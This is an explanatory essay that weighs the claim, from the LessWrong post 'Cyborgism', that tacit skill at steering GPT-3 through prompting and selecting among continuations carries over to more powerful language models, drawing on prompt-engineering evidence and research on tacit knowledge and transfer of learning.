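# Does skill at steering weak language models carry over to more powerful ones?

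## The claim and the argument behind it

Steering a language model means getting it to produce a chosen kind of text by writing, editing and selecting text, without changing the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). In the early 2020s, a few people spent months steering GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. One of them was a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, who wrote "Testimony of a Cyborg", an appendix to Nicholas Kees and Janus's *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In the appendix, Janus predicted that the tacit knowledge behind steering GPT-3 would carry over to more powerful models, because the skill "does not mostly hinge on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person can do but that the person cannot fully put into words.

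Janus had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months, and listed the prediction as the last of three indirect benefits of doing so. The direct benefit was small, because Janus wanted help with alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, and found GPT-3 still too weak to give much. A good part of the case for practising therefore depended on models that did not exist yet.

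### What cyborgism proposed

OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of alignment research to automated assistants. Kees and Janus thought this was dangerous and made poor use of existing models. They argued that GPT models are bad at pursuing goals, staying coherent over long documents, keeping to facts about the actual world and behaving reliably, and that fixing these weaknesses would move developers towards autonomous agents, which they regarded as the main threat to humanity. They proposed leaving the models as they were and having a person supply the missing abilities. Their "cyborg" is a person who operates a model with specialised tools (chiefly Loom, an interface that displays many continuations as a branching tree) and has good intuitions about what the model will produce. They wanted to build more such tools and train alignment researchers to use them.

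Kees and Janus favored starting early because they expected a dangerous agent to follow soon after automated researchers became really useful, leaving little time to benefit from them. Janus also expected the next generation of models to be much more useful for alignment research than GPT-3. People who already knew how to steer models by then would not have to spend that limited time learning.

### How a language model produces text

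A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: after "The cat sat on the", perhaps 40 per cent for "mat", 10 per cent for "floor", and small shares for thousands of others. A program draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A few hundred rounds of this give a page. If c is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens that follow, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

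P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Small uncertainties compound quickly in a product like this. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the chance that a run takes it every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Two runs from one prompt will therefore almost always differ. Each token drawn also becomes part of the text the model continues, so it affects which tokens are likely to follow. Kees and Janus point out that one wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely, because the model is now continuing a text with a mistake in it. A person can therefore steer by changing the text, or by running the model several times and keeping the continuation closest to what they want.

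A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, news, code and forum conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology to write what they do next. The original GPT-3 was a base model, and its output could look like disobedience to anyone who expected answers.

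OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and three similar requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern the text would follow on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, answered "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

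A user of the base model can get an explanation too, but has to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with one. This might be the opening of a picture book, with a title, an age range, and a first sentence about a very tall rocket. The user is steering on a small scale by choosing that opening and noticing when the continuation drifts into something else.

The difference between the two models came from post-training, which is any training after next-token prediction that turns a base model into an assistant. Raters hired by OpenAI wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. This took less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in pre-training. OpenAI said it mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had but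 that were hard to reach through prompting alone. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI added text before GPT-3's prompt to get it to follow instructions.

These results matter for Janus's prediction because they separate a model's size from how easy it is to instruct, and "more powerful" tends to cover both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, says in its first line that size alone does not make a model better at following a user's intent. A model can also become much easier to instruct without becoming bigger. By 2022, OpenAI's post-training was doing for every customer some of what a skilled GPT-3 user had done by hand in 2020. Janus knew of post-trained models when making the prediction but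 almost never used them, partly because their outputs vary less and so leave less to choose from.

An assistant model is a post-trained model that answers as one consistent character in a conversation. Most modern language models are offered to users in this form, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A base model can roughly play this character without post-training. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic mention a 2021 experiment in which placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request was enough to get helpful replies. They think post-training refines that character and leaves a text predictor underneath, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a person who steers an assistant is still steering a text predictor, with one character already chosen, which gives some reason to hope that old intuitions are still partly useful.

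A reasoning model is an assistant model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, without being asked. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early one, so no such model was on the market when Janus made the prediction. Users of GPT-3 had to prompt the model for these steps, a technique now called chain-of-thought prompting. Janus reports writing about it in 2020, two years before it was widely recognised.

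### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the prediction has five steps.

1. Some people can steer GPT-3 into precise targets by means of tacit knowledge.
2. The reason this works does not mostly lie in GPT-3's temporary weaknesses.
3. A skill that does not rest on a system's weaknesses carries over to more powerful successors.
4. So this skill will carry over.
5. So practice on weak models prepares a person for strong ones.

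Janus asserts (1) and (2), infers (4), and presents (5) as the benefit of having practised. Janus never states premise (3), but the reason Janus gives supports the prediction only if something like (3) is true.

The claim is worded cautiously. Janus *expects* the skill to carry over but gives no probability. Because of the word "mostly", (2) would still be true if two fifths of what a skilled user did was compensation for GPT-3's failings, in which case only the other three fifths might carry over. One obsolete trick therefore does not refute Janus, and one that still works supports the claim only weakly.

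On a strict reading, Janus predicted only that skill with one base model would carry over to stronger base models. Kees and Janus mostly use "GPT" for base models, and Janus introduces the prediction by discussing practice on weak "simulators", their word for models that generate text by repeated prediction and sampling. Extending the prediction to the assistant and reasoning models that most people now use requires an argument that Janus did not give.

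The evidence offered for (1) is Janus's own report. Kees and Janus concede in the body of the post that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal.

Premise (2) is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. The human in a cyborg supplies goals, coherence, a grip on the facts and reliability, all of which GPT-3 lacked and developers were trying to build in. That looks very much like a skill that depends on the model's weaknesses. Kees and Janus would answer that the same traits are strengths for someone who uses them well, because a model with no fixed goal can follow any line of thought, and one whose outputs vary widely will sometimes produce an excellent one. This is a fair answer for some of what a skilled user does, but not all of it. Discarding nonsensical continuations is useful only while the model produces them, whereas choosing among sensible continuations stays useful as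 long as the model's default direction differs from the one the user wants. Janus describes doing both, and says that selection is a way of steering as well as a check on quality. Premise (2) depends on how much of a skilled user's work each accounts for, and Janus gives no estimate.

Premise (3) is false as a general rule, because a skill can depend on features that are neither strengths nor weaknesses and that a successor lacks. For example, a touch typist's speed depends on the layout of the keys, which is not a weakness of the keyboard, and the typist would lose most of that speed on a better keyboard with a different layout. In GPT-3's case, such features include its tendency to continue any document and users' access to many different continuations of one prompt. To get from (2) to (4), Janus must also assume that more powerful models stay similar to GPT-3 in the respects the skill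 depends on. That is plausible for stronger base models, because they have the same training objective, but much less obvious for models with heavy post-training.

Step (5) requires more than (4), because the hours spent on GPT-3 could have gone to something else, including learning to steer the strong model once it arrived. Suppose that learning to steer either model from scratch takes 200 hours, and that half of what a person learns on the weak model carries over. Two hundred hours of early practice then save 100 hours later. The early practice is worthwhile only if an hour after the strong model arrives is worth more than twice an hour before. Kees and Janus had a reason to think later hours would be worth more, since they expected a short period between useful models and dangerous ones. Someone who expects that period to last for decades has much less reason to accept (5), even if they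 fully accept (4).

Steering may also have limited value with more powerful models, even if the skill carries over perfectly. Readers of the post brought up Amdahl's law, a result from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when part of it cannot be shared out. If a model can take over a share p of the work, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p is a half and 10 when p is nine tenths. The person doing the rest becomes the bottleneck, and one reader concluded that agents that need no steering would do better.

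Early practice might have been worthwhile even if (4) is false, because the other two benefits Janus listed don't require skill at steering to carry over. These were a better understanding of how language models behave and a readiness to notice strange behaviour that casual users miss. Janus's main example of the understanding gained through early practice is that chain-of-thought prompting was noticed early.

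### What it would mean for the skill to carry over

People who disagree about the prediction are sometimes talking about different things. Some may be asking whether a prompt written for an older model still gets the desired result from a newer one. Others may be asking whether a technique, such as presenting a request as the opening of a document, still works better than asking plainly. Still others may be asking whether a person who practised on GPT-3 has an ability that gets more out of the newer model than someone who knows the subject equally well but did not practise.

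The answers can differ. The picture-book opening might still get a good explanation of the moon landing from an assistant model, but the technique behind it could be worthless because a plain request now works just as well. Or the person's ability might carry over even though the old prompt fails. For example, the assistant might comment on the draft where GPT-3 would have continued it, and the person who wrote the prompt might see the problem at once and write another that works.

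Janus's prediction is about tacit knowledge, so testing it is harder than testing particular prompts or named techniques, which a script can run on two models in an afternoon. A test of the ability has to compare people who have long practice on a weak model with people who don't, all working on the same strong model. Someone who gets far better text from a 2026 model than from GPT-3 has shown that the model improved. If a beginner gets equally good text by asking plainly, the old practice no longer makes a difference on that task.

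## What a skilled user of GPT-3 did

The appendix to *Cyborgism* gives a fairly detailed account of how Janus steered GPT-3. Most of the method is easy to describe, though hard to do well.

Janus began in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3. The game casts the model as a dungeon master who responds to the player's moves. Janus soon dropped this format and let the model write long stretches of fiction and simulated history, with only small interventions. For the first month or two the results were chaotic, and a simulation of a historical period would slide into science fiction or psychological horror. Janus kept the characters and the period recognisable by regenerating, cutting short or editing any continuation that didn't fit.

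Janus learned from this that the first continuation is usually far worse than the best one GPT-3 can produce from the same prompt. But AI Dungeon showed only one continuation at a time, and each retry took about 15 seconds. Janus saved the alternatives in linked documents, then wrote a web application that ran many games in parallel and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Around this time the writing improved so abruptly that Janus was at points almost convinced that AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, though it had not.

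### The working method

The resulting routine started with a premise, meaning a document of some recognisable kind, such as a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations. Even for technical subjects, Janus placed the idea under discussion inside an invented document to see what followed. Janus then generated continuations until one was good enough, which took fewer than five on average but sometimes more than 100. Janus picked a point in that continuation to branch from, usually no more than a paragraph further on, and repeated the process from there.

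Janus typed very little during all this, often just the first half of a sentence or a single word. One reason was that Janus liked to generate text in styles that were hard to write by hand, and a clumsy addition would have made the text after it worse.

For example, suppose a user wants a strong objection to a plan for a new footbridge. The user writes up the plan as a forum post, adds two short comments underneath, and begins a third with the name of a retired engineer. GPT-3 returns five continuations. In two the engineer likes the plan, in one he tells a joke, in one the thread ends, and in one he asks who will pay to repaint the steel. The user keeps the question about repainting, deletes a friendly sentence after it, types "The bigger problem is", and generates five more.

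Janus's largest tree of text ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. Janus also reused passages from old trees as prompts, and could return to any point, change it and continue in another direction. Janus used GPT-3 for tasks such as drafting forum posts from outlines, generating comment sections for drafts, and criticising ideas in dialogue with simulated researchers. Janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change along the way.

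### Loom

Janus named the interface after a device that GPT-3 wrote about in one of the AI Dungeon stories. A character interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time" that weaves possible futures into one history. Janus steered another character into asking about it, and a later branch contained an operating manual for the device. Janus then got direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and built a working version.

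Loom stores a text as a tree. The opening prompt is the root, each continuation branches from the passage it continues, and the path from the root to any point is one complete document. According to socketteer's project page, *loom*, the user can choose how many continuations to generate, read a single path as ordinary prose or view the whole tree, edit passages in place, and save the tree as a file.

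Most applications hide this structure. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who wrote extensively about using GPT-3, points out that the player can rewind and try again but only ever sees the current branch. Showing all the branches would mean generating many more samples, most of which nobody would read.

Where the user branches also matters. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a writing tool of the same kind and a way to choose branching points automatically. The model sometimes gives one token a probability above 0.99, and forcing an alternative there mostly produces nonsense. When it spreads the probability over several tokens, each may lead somewhere sensible. The tool can sample different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a point where one token has a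 probability of 0.99 nearly always gets a single branch, while one where four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets three or four.

GPT-3 could process only a few pages of text at once, so in a long story it no longer had access to the beginning. Reynolds and McDonell report that their users nevertheless found long stories surprisingly easy to keep consistent. Some of the continuations happened to fit the earlier events, and the user kept those.

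### The arithmetic of selection

Choosing one of N continuations supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit halves the possibilities. That is 2.3 bits for 5 continuations and 6.6 bits for 100. Choosing among 100 takes twenty times as much reading for less than three times as much information, so it makes sense that Janus usually chose among fewer than five.

Typing can supply information with less effort than choosing among continuations. If the model gives a word probability q, a user who types that word supplies log₂(1/q) bits. For a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000, this is about 10 bits, more than the user would supply by choosing one of 100 whole continuations. This helps explain why a single typed word could change the direction of a text.

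These are upper limits. A user who picks one of N continuations at random gets no closer to the text they want. The information in a choice is useful only to the extent that the user can tell which continuation better suits their purpose.

A suitable continuation also has to turn up in the first place. If each sample has a desired property with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples has it is

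1 − (1 − p)^N

If 5 per cent of samples have a property the user wants, the chance of finding at least one is 23 per cent with 5 samples and 99 per cent with 100. If the user wants two such properties at once, and they occur independently, only 0.25 per cent of samples have both, and 100 samples give a 22 per cent chance of finding one. Janus ran into this limit in practice, and reports being able to control any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once.

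Branching often, within a paragraph or so, saves a lot of work. Suppose a page has five paragraphs, and each has a one in five chance of going the way the user wants if the previous ones did. A page generated in one go has a 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, chance of being right throughout, so the user would have to generate about 3,125 pages to get one. A user who regenerates each paragraph until it is good before moving on needs about five tries per paragraph, or 25 paragraphs in total. The method therefore depends largely on patience, which a beginner can have too.

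### Writing the prompt

Selecting among samples helps little when the model rarely writes what the user wants. A better prompt raises p, the probability that a given continuation is suitable, so the user has fewer samples to read. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one suitable continuation, a user needs 45 samples when p is 0.05 but only 11 when p is 0.2.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains how to write such prompts. It points out that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways anyone might continue a text, not just how one particular person would, and that these include many the user never thought of. So a good prompt has to fit the continuation the user wants and also make the unwanted ones implausible.

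They illustrate this with a translation prompt. The simplest version puts the instruction "Translate French to English:" before a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The most common failure is that GPT-3 adds another French sentence, since passages for translation often contain several. Starting a new line after the French makes English more likely, but a passage can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" also helps, because it makes a longer passage less likely. Quotation marks help too by showing where the sentence ends, although it could still be part of a dialogue with several quotations. The most reliable version puts the label "French:" before the sentence and ends with the label "English:" on a new line, after which hardly anything except an English translation could plausibly come next. The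 labels leave far fewer other documents that the text could belong to, though they describe the task no better than the original instruction did.

Reynolds and McDonell also tested some prompts on a standard set of French sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared their prompts with the format in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper, with and without solved examples of the task in the prompt (including them is called few-shot prompting). The table gives the scores from their own runs on two models smaller than the full GPT-3.

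| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, the two labels alone scored almost 15 points more than OpenAI's format without examples, and over 5 points more than OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding one solved example to the labels made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and concluded that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuing story. However, OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that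 test because their access was limited.

This is good evidence that wording made a large difference on at least one task, but not that practice helps people find the right wording. Two labels and a colon are about the simplest prompt anyone could write, and a beginner might try them first.

Another method is to name a character or situation that stands for a complicated intention, such as the "masterful French translator" in the last row. In that prompt, a French phrase is followed by the statement that the translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". Reynolds and McDonell also describe a user who wants a discussion partner that is thorough, explains things simply and points out mistakes. If the user lists these demands, the model might write a comic scene in which the partner objects to everything and grows more and more exasperated. If the user instead sets up a conversation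 between a teacher and a student, that situation already implies the demands, and the model is less likely to drift away from them.

Arram Sabeti, an early GPT-3 user, tried something similar with fiction in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. Sabeti kept the title and author's name the same, wrote four opening lines to go above them, and predicted how the lines would rank by story quality. "Here is an award winning short story" was ranked first, and "I wrote this short story plz enjoy" third. Sabeti generated five stories from each line and published them without selecting the best, leaving out only four outputs that weren't stories. The quality followed the predicted order. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar", while in a story from the lowest-ranked line, some children find insects in the ground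 and run home to tell their parents. But Sabeti was the only judge and knew which line each story came from.

### Four abilities

Someone who works this way has to predict how a text will continue, write text that constrains the continuation, judge where each branch leads, and diagnose why a continuation went wrong. These abilities are worth considering separately because a later model could make one of them pointless and leave the others as valuable as before.

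Sabeti's ranking is a simple case of prediction. Another is sensing where a text could go several ways, which lets a user choose branching points by eye, much as Reynolds and McDonell's tool chooses them from the model's probabilities. Even a very practised user's predictions are limited. Janus foresaw that the story about the Loom of Time would produce some revelation related to building a better interface, but not that it would take the form of a manual.

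Writing a constraint reverses prediction, because the user starts with the desired continuation and looks for a text that would lead to it. The translation prompts are an easy case because the user can say exactly what counts as success. It is harder to write the opening of an essay so that a good and original argument would naturally follow, because the user doesn't yet know what the argument is.

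Judging branches means considering what each one could lead to as well as how well it is written. The best-written paragraph of five may make the story hard to continue, while a plainer one may introduce a character the user will need two pages later. In the footbridge example, the joke might have been the most entertaining comment, but once a thread turns to jokes, later comments tend to be jokes too.

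Scott Alexander's blog post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a good example of diagnosis. GPT-3 sometimes makes mistakes such as giving a character in a Victorian story a mobile phone. The characters may then start to wonder whether they are in a dream or a simulation. According to Janus, this happens because the model continues the text as if a person had written it, and a person who put a phone in a Victorian story was probably writing some odd kind of science fiction. A user who understands this can go back and delete the phone, rather than spend pages trying to talk the characters out of their doubts.

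Much of this probably isn't specific to GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell argue in their paper on prompts that people have already done the hardest part by spending their lives learning how language works, and only need to adapt this knowledge to the model's peculiarities. They also expected their methods to work on any model trained to predict a huge body of human writing, which is close to what Janus predicted two years later. Their argument makes it more plausible that the skill carries over, but it also makes practice on GPT-3 look less important, since a good novelist or editor who had never used a language model might already have most of the skill.

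### How strong the evidence is

Neither Janus nor Reynolds and McDonell compared experienced users with beginners on the same task. The case for premise (1), that some people can steer GPT-3 to precise targets using tacit knowledge, depends on users' reports about themselves and the texts they chose to publish.

Alexander's post quotes a chapter of Harry Potter fan fiction in which the characters seem close to working out that a language model is writing them. He calls it a "rigged demo". Janus had spent a long time branching the story and picked a favourite version, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. The result shows that GPT-3 and a patient user could produce this text, but not how many attempts it took or whether another patient user would have done worse.

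It is even harder to tell how *precise* the steering was. To measure this, someone would have to write down the target beforehand and compare the finished text with it. Janus mostly explored without a fixed purpose and changed direction when something interesting appeared. This is a good way to use the model, but it makes success easy to claim, because the target can change to fit the text.

Some of the improvement was probably due to the tools. By Janus's own account, it came suddenly, at about the time when a dozen continuations first appeared on one screen. The model was the same, and Janus can't have learned very much about it in the meantime. If one sample in twenty is excellent, seeing twelve samples instead of one raises the chance of seeing an excellent one from 5 to 46 per cent, regardless of the user's skill. Janus had also had weeks of practice in choosing by then, so skill probably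 contributed too, but the account gives no way to separate the two effects.

Reynolds and McDonell had five people test their interface. The five wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with GPT-3, and three of them reported a sense of creative freedom they hadn't imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell thought the stories were often astonishingly good. These results suggest that people other than Janus could use the method. But Reynolds and McDonell were judging the results of their own tool, and nobody tested how the five would have done without it or whether they improved over time.

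More independent evidence comes from people who reached similar conclusions on their own. Reynolds and McDonell credit Branwen with the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities and with writing extensively about how to prompt it. They also mention Sabeti's work on context, as well as two users who got better results on math problems by leading GPT-3 through them in steps. Sabeti warned that GPT-3 failing at a task shows only that the prompt didn't work. Since several people separately found that the same model gave far better results when they approached it differently, there was very likely something to learn. It is less clear that learning it took months, since Sabeti's trick of adding "award winning" can be explained in a sentence.

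In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of Janus's writings, a sympathetic former housemate calls the published fictions impressive feats of prompting and selection. But the housemate also recalls that people in the house found it fairly difficult to get GPT-4's base model to play a consistently helpful assistant, and that they tried and failed to predict stock prices with it. The preface argues that even very good prompting could not get much economic value out of base models, because it is hard to write a document that would naturally continue with, say, a working program with exactly the features the user needs.

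This fits with how little direct help Janus got from GPT-3 in alignment research, especially with technical tasks such as formalising ideas. The model was better at suggesting ideas, and it became a running joke that Janus would answer a collaborator's proposal by saying GPT had come up with it days or months earlier. This doesn't contradict premise (1), because a person can steer a model very well and still find that it can't do the work. But it does mean that the evidence mostly covers fiction, speculation and brainstorming, where many different texts would count as a success.

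Experienced users probably got better text out of GPT-3 than newcomers did, but it is unclear how much of their advantage was tacit knowledge. A newcomer could read a description of the method in twenty minutes, install Loom and generate a hundred continuations the same afternoon. The tacit knowledge is whatever that newcomer would still lack, perhaps a sense of which dull paragraph is about to become interesting.

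## Tacit knowledge and how skill carries over to a changed task

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argues that nobody acquires know-how just by accumulating facts. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position, or notices but can't apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would also have to know when to use that one.

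Ryle held that one can always explain a skilled person's success "in principle, if not in practice". But people extract these explanations from skilled work afterwards, and he thought they mainly help beginners. He gave literary style, which is close to what a GPT-3 user needs, as one example of something teachers can train but can't hand over as information. In *Knowing How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered*, Snowdon later questioned whether the two are really different types of knowledge. Janus's prediction can be true either way, as long as instructions alone don't make someone good at steering.

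### Why some knowledge is hard to pass on

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, popularised the idea of tacit knowledge. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this is possible. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small movements, but she attends to the ride as a whole and is aware of the movements mainly through their result. If she concentrates on each one, she rides worse. Polanyi finds the same structure when a doctor recognises a disease at the bedside, or when someone reads a mood in a face without being able to say which features revealed it. Similarly, a GPT-3 user comparing five continuations may attend to where the story is going while relying on details of wording and pace that they couldn't list.

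Skilled people sometimes fail to explain things that could be explained. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents people from explaining it. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but the person who has it is keeping it secret or doesn't realise others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and science could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a society, and includes a baker's sense of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make this third kind explicit.

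Learners can't easily tell these kinds apart, because relational knowledge feels exactly like the other kinds until somebody writes it down. Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new device, the TEA laser, and found that they had to spend time with people who already knew how. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that much of what they picked up was relational, so somebody could have written it down. A user who reports that steering is hard to put into words therefore hasn't shown that it can't be written down.

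Steering GPT-3 took little bodily skill beyond typing. Much of the tacit knowledge involved was relational, meaning that it could be put into words but was hard to find until someone published it. For example, it takes only one sentence to advise someone to branch within a paragraph, to delete an anachronism instead of arguing with the characters about it, or to end a translation prompt with "English:".

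Judging whether a comment sounds like a retired engineer, or whether a paragraph is good, draws mostly on collective knowledge. That knowledge should help with any model that imitates human writing but, as Reynolds and McDonell pointed out, people have most of it before they start using GPT-3.

The remaining part of the skill is a feel for GPT-3's tendencies, such as how readily its historical fiction turns into horror. Someone could measure and describe these tendencies by generating thousands of continuations, but in practice users learn them by exposure. This part of the skill probably takes the most time with the model, often months, to learn. It is also the part most likely to stop being useful when the model changes.

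### Could a guide or a recording pass the skill on?

*The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 post on LessWrong, is a written introduction for newcomers. It explains several ways to think about language models, for example as systems that solve for a text under constraints. A guide like this can pass on relational knowledge and save a beginner from some bad explanations of what the model is doing. But a reader could agree with all of it and still choose dull branches, just as a chess player can know all the maxims and still play badly. According to Polanyi, instructions always leave a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't say.

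A recorded session could do more, especially because Loom saves the rejected continuations along with the chosen ones. A learner could go through a skilled user's tree, choose a continuation at each branch before looking at the user's choice, and compare the two. With five continuations at each branch, random guessing would match the user's choice 20 per cent of the time. A learner whose matches rose from 30 to 60 per cent on trees they hadn't seen would have learned something, even if neither person could say what it was.

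Polanyi would probably have expected this to work to some extent. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his view that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules the master doesn't consciously know. But his apprentice works alongside the master, whereas a saved tree doesn't show what the user was hoping for when they rejected a good paragraph. The learner might also pick up the user's taste in fiction without getting any better at reaching targets of their own. If the exercise worked, people could acquire the knowledge without months of practice on a weak model, though someone would still have to make the trees.

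### What practice on one task does for another

Psychologists call the effect of practice on one task on performance at another "transfer". It is positive when the practice helps and negative when old habits make the new performance worse. Both can happen at once, as when a fast typist moves from an English keyboard to a French one. Twenty-one of the 26 letters are in the same place, so the typist can still type many words without looking. But A and Q have swapped places, as have W and Z, and M has moved. A typist who types "want" from habit now produces "zqnt", a mistake that a beginner hunting for each key would not make.

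The typist is probably still faster than the beginner on the first day. On a Dvorak keyboard, where only A and M keep their places, the typist might do little better than the beginner at first but improve much faster, since typing without looking and keeping a steady rhythm are useful on any layout. If experienced GPT-3 users similarly learned to use a new model faster than beginners, that would count in Janus's favour, even if they did no better in the first hour.

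An early experiment found that transfer can be narrow. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they took tests in which they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals. Their improvement carried over only in part, and more in speed than in accuracy. Eight people who had no practice took three of the tests twice. They were a little faster the second time but missed more words, so a gain in speed doesn't necessarily come from training.

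Individual results varied widely. One person, W, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and cut the time for a set of pages from 617 to 431 seconds and the errors from 22 to 11. W was then hardly any faster at marking other parts of speech, and errors on them rose from 15 to 50. Another person, T, also practised on verbs, but T's errors on other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking single records too seriously, because the pages varied in difficulty.

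They attributed the improvement that did carry over to "identical elements", particular things the old and new tasks had in common. People who had practised on *e* and *s* improved most in accuracy on pairs that included one of those letters, on pages of the same style. This explanation is sensible but leaves open what counts as an element. A GPT-3 user who learned to generate several continuations and choose one can do the same with almost any language model, but a user who learned that a certain phrase tends to turn GPT-3's stories into horror may find that it doesn't have that effect on a successor.

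Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, reviewed a century of research on transfer and found that psychologists disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how "far" a transfer was. They proposed describing what a person has learned, such as a fixed procedure or a general principle, separately from how the new setting differs from the old one. Settings can differ in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social situation, and medium.

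On this scheme, going from writing fiction with GPT-3 to writing it with a stronger base model is near transfer, because hardly anything changes except the model and perhaps the year. But Janus wanted later models to help with alignment research, while most of the evidence of skill with GPT-3 comes from fiction and speculation. Moving to alignment research also changes the subject and the purpose, so success at near transfer would give only limited support to Janus's hope.

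Practice can also stop people from looking for an easier method. Abraham Luchins's *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) describes experiments in which people measured out a set amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method works here (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised used the long method, whereas people who hadn't practised nearly always found the short one. Luchins then set a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the long method fails. Many of the practised people couldn't solve it, although 28 − 3 gives the answer.

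A typist used to a QWERTY keyboard who tries to type "want" on a French one sees "zqnt" and knows something is wrong. Luchins's subjects got the right amount of water with the long method they had learned, so they had no reason to look for a shorter one. An experienced GPT-3 user could make the same mistake by writing a prompt as an elaborate forum thread to get an objection that a newer model would give on request. The thread still works, and the user may take its success as evidence that the old skill is still needed.

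### When a user's intuition deserves trust

A user's feel for a model is a kind of intuition, and Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain when to trust intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often very good. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly can't. The two also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when the conditions don't hold.

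Within one model, the conditions hold well for short-range predictions. The frequencies of different continuations are stable as long as the weights don't change, so a user who reads thousands of continuations can learn what to expect. The user can also check a prediction about the next paragraph within seconds.

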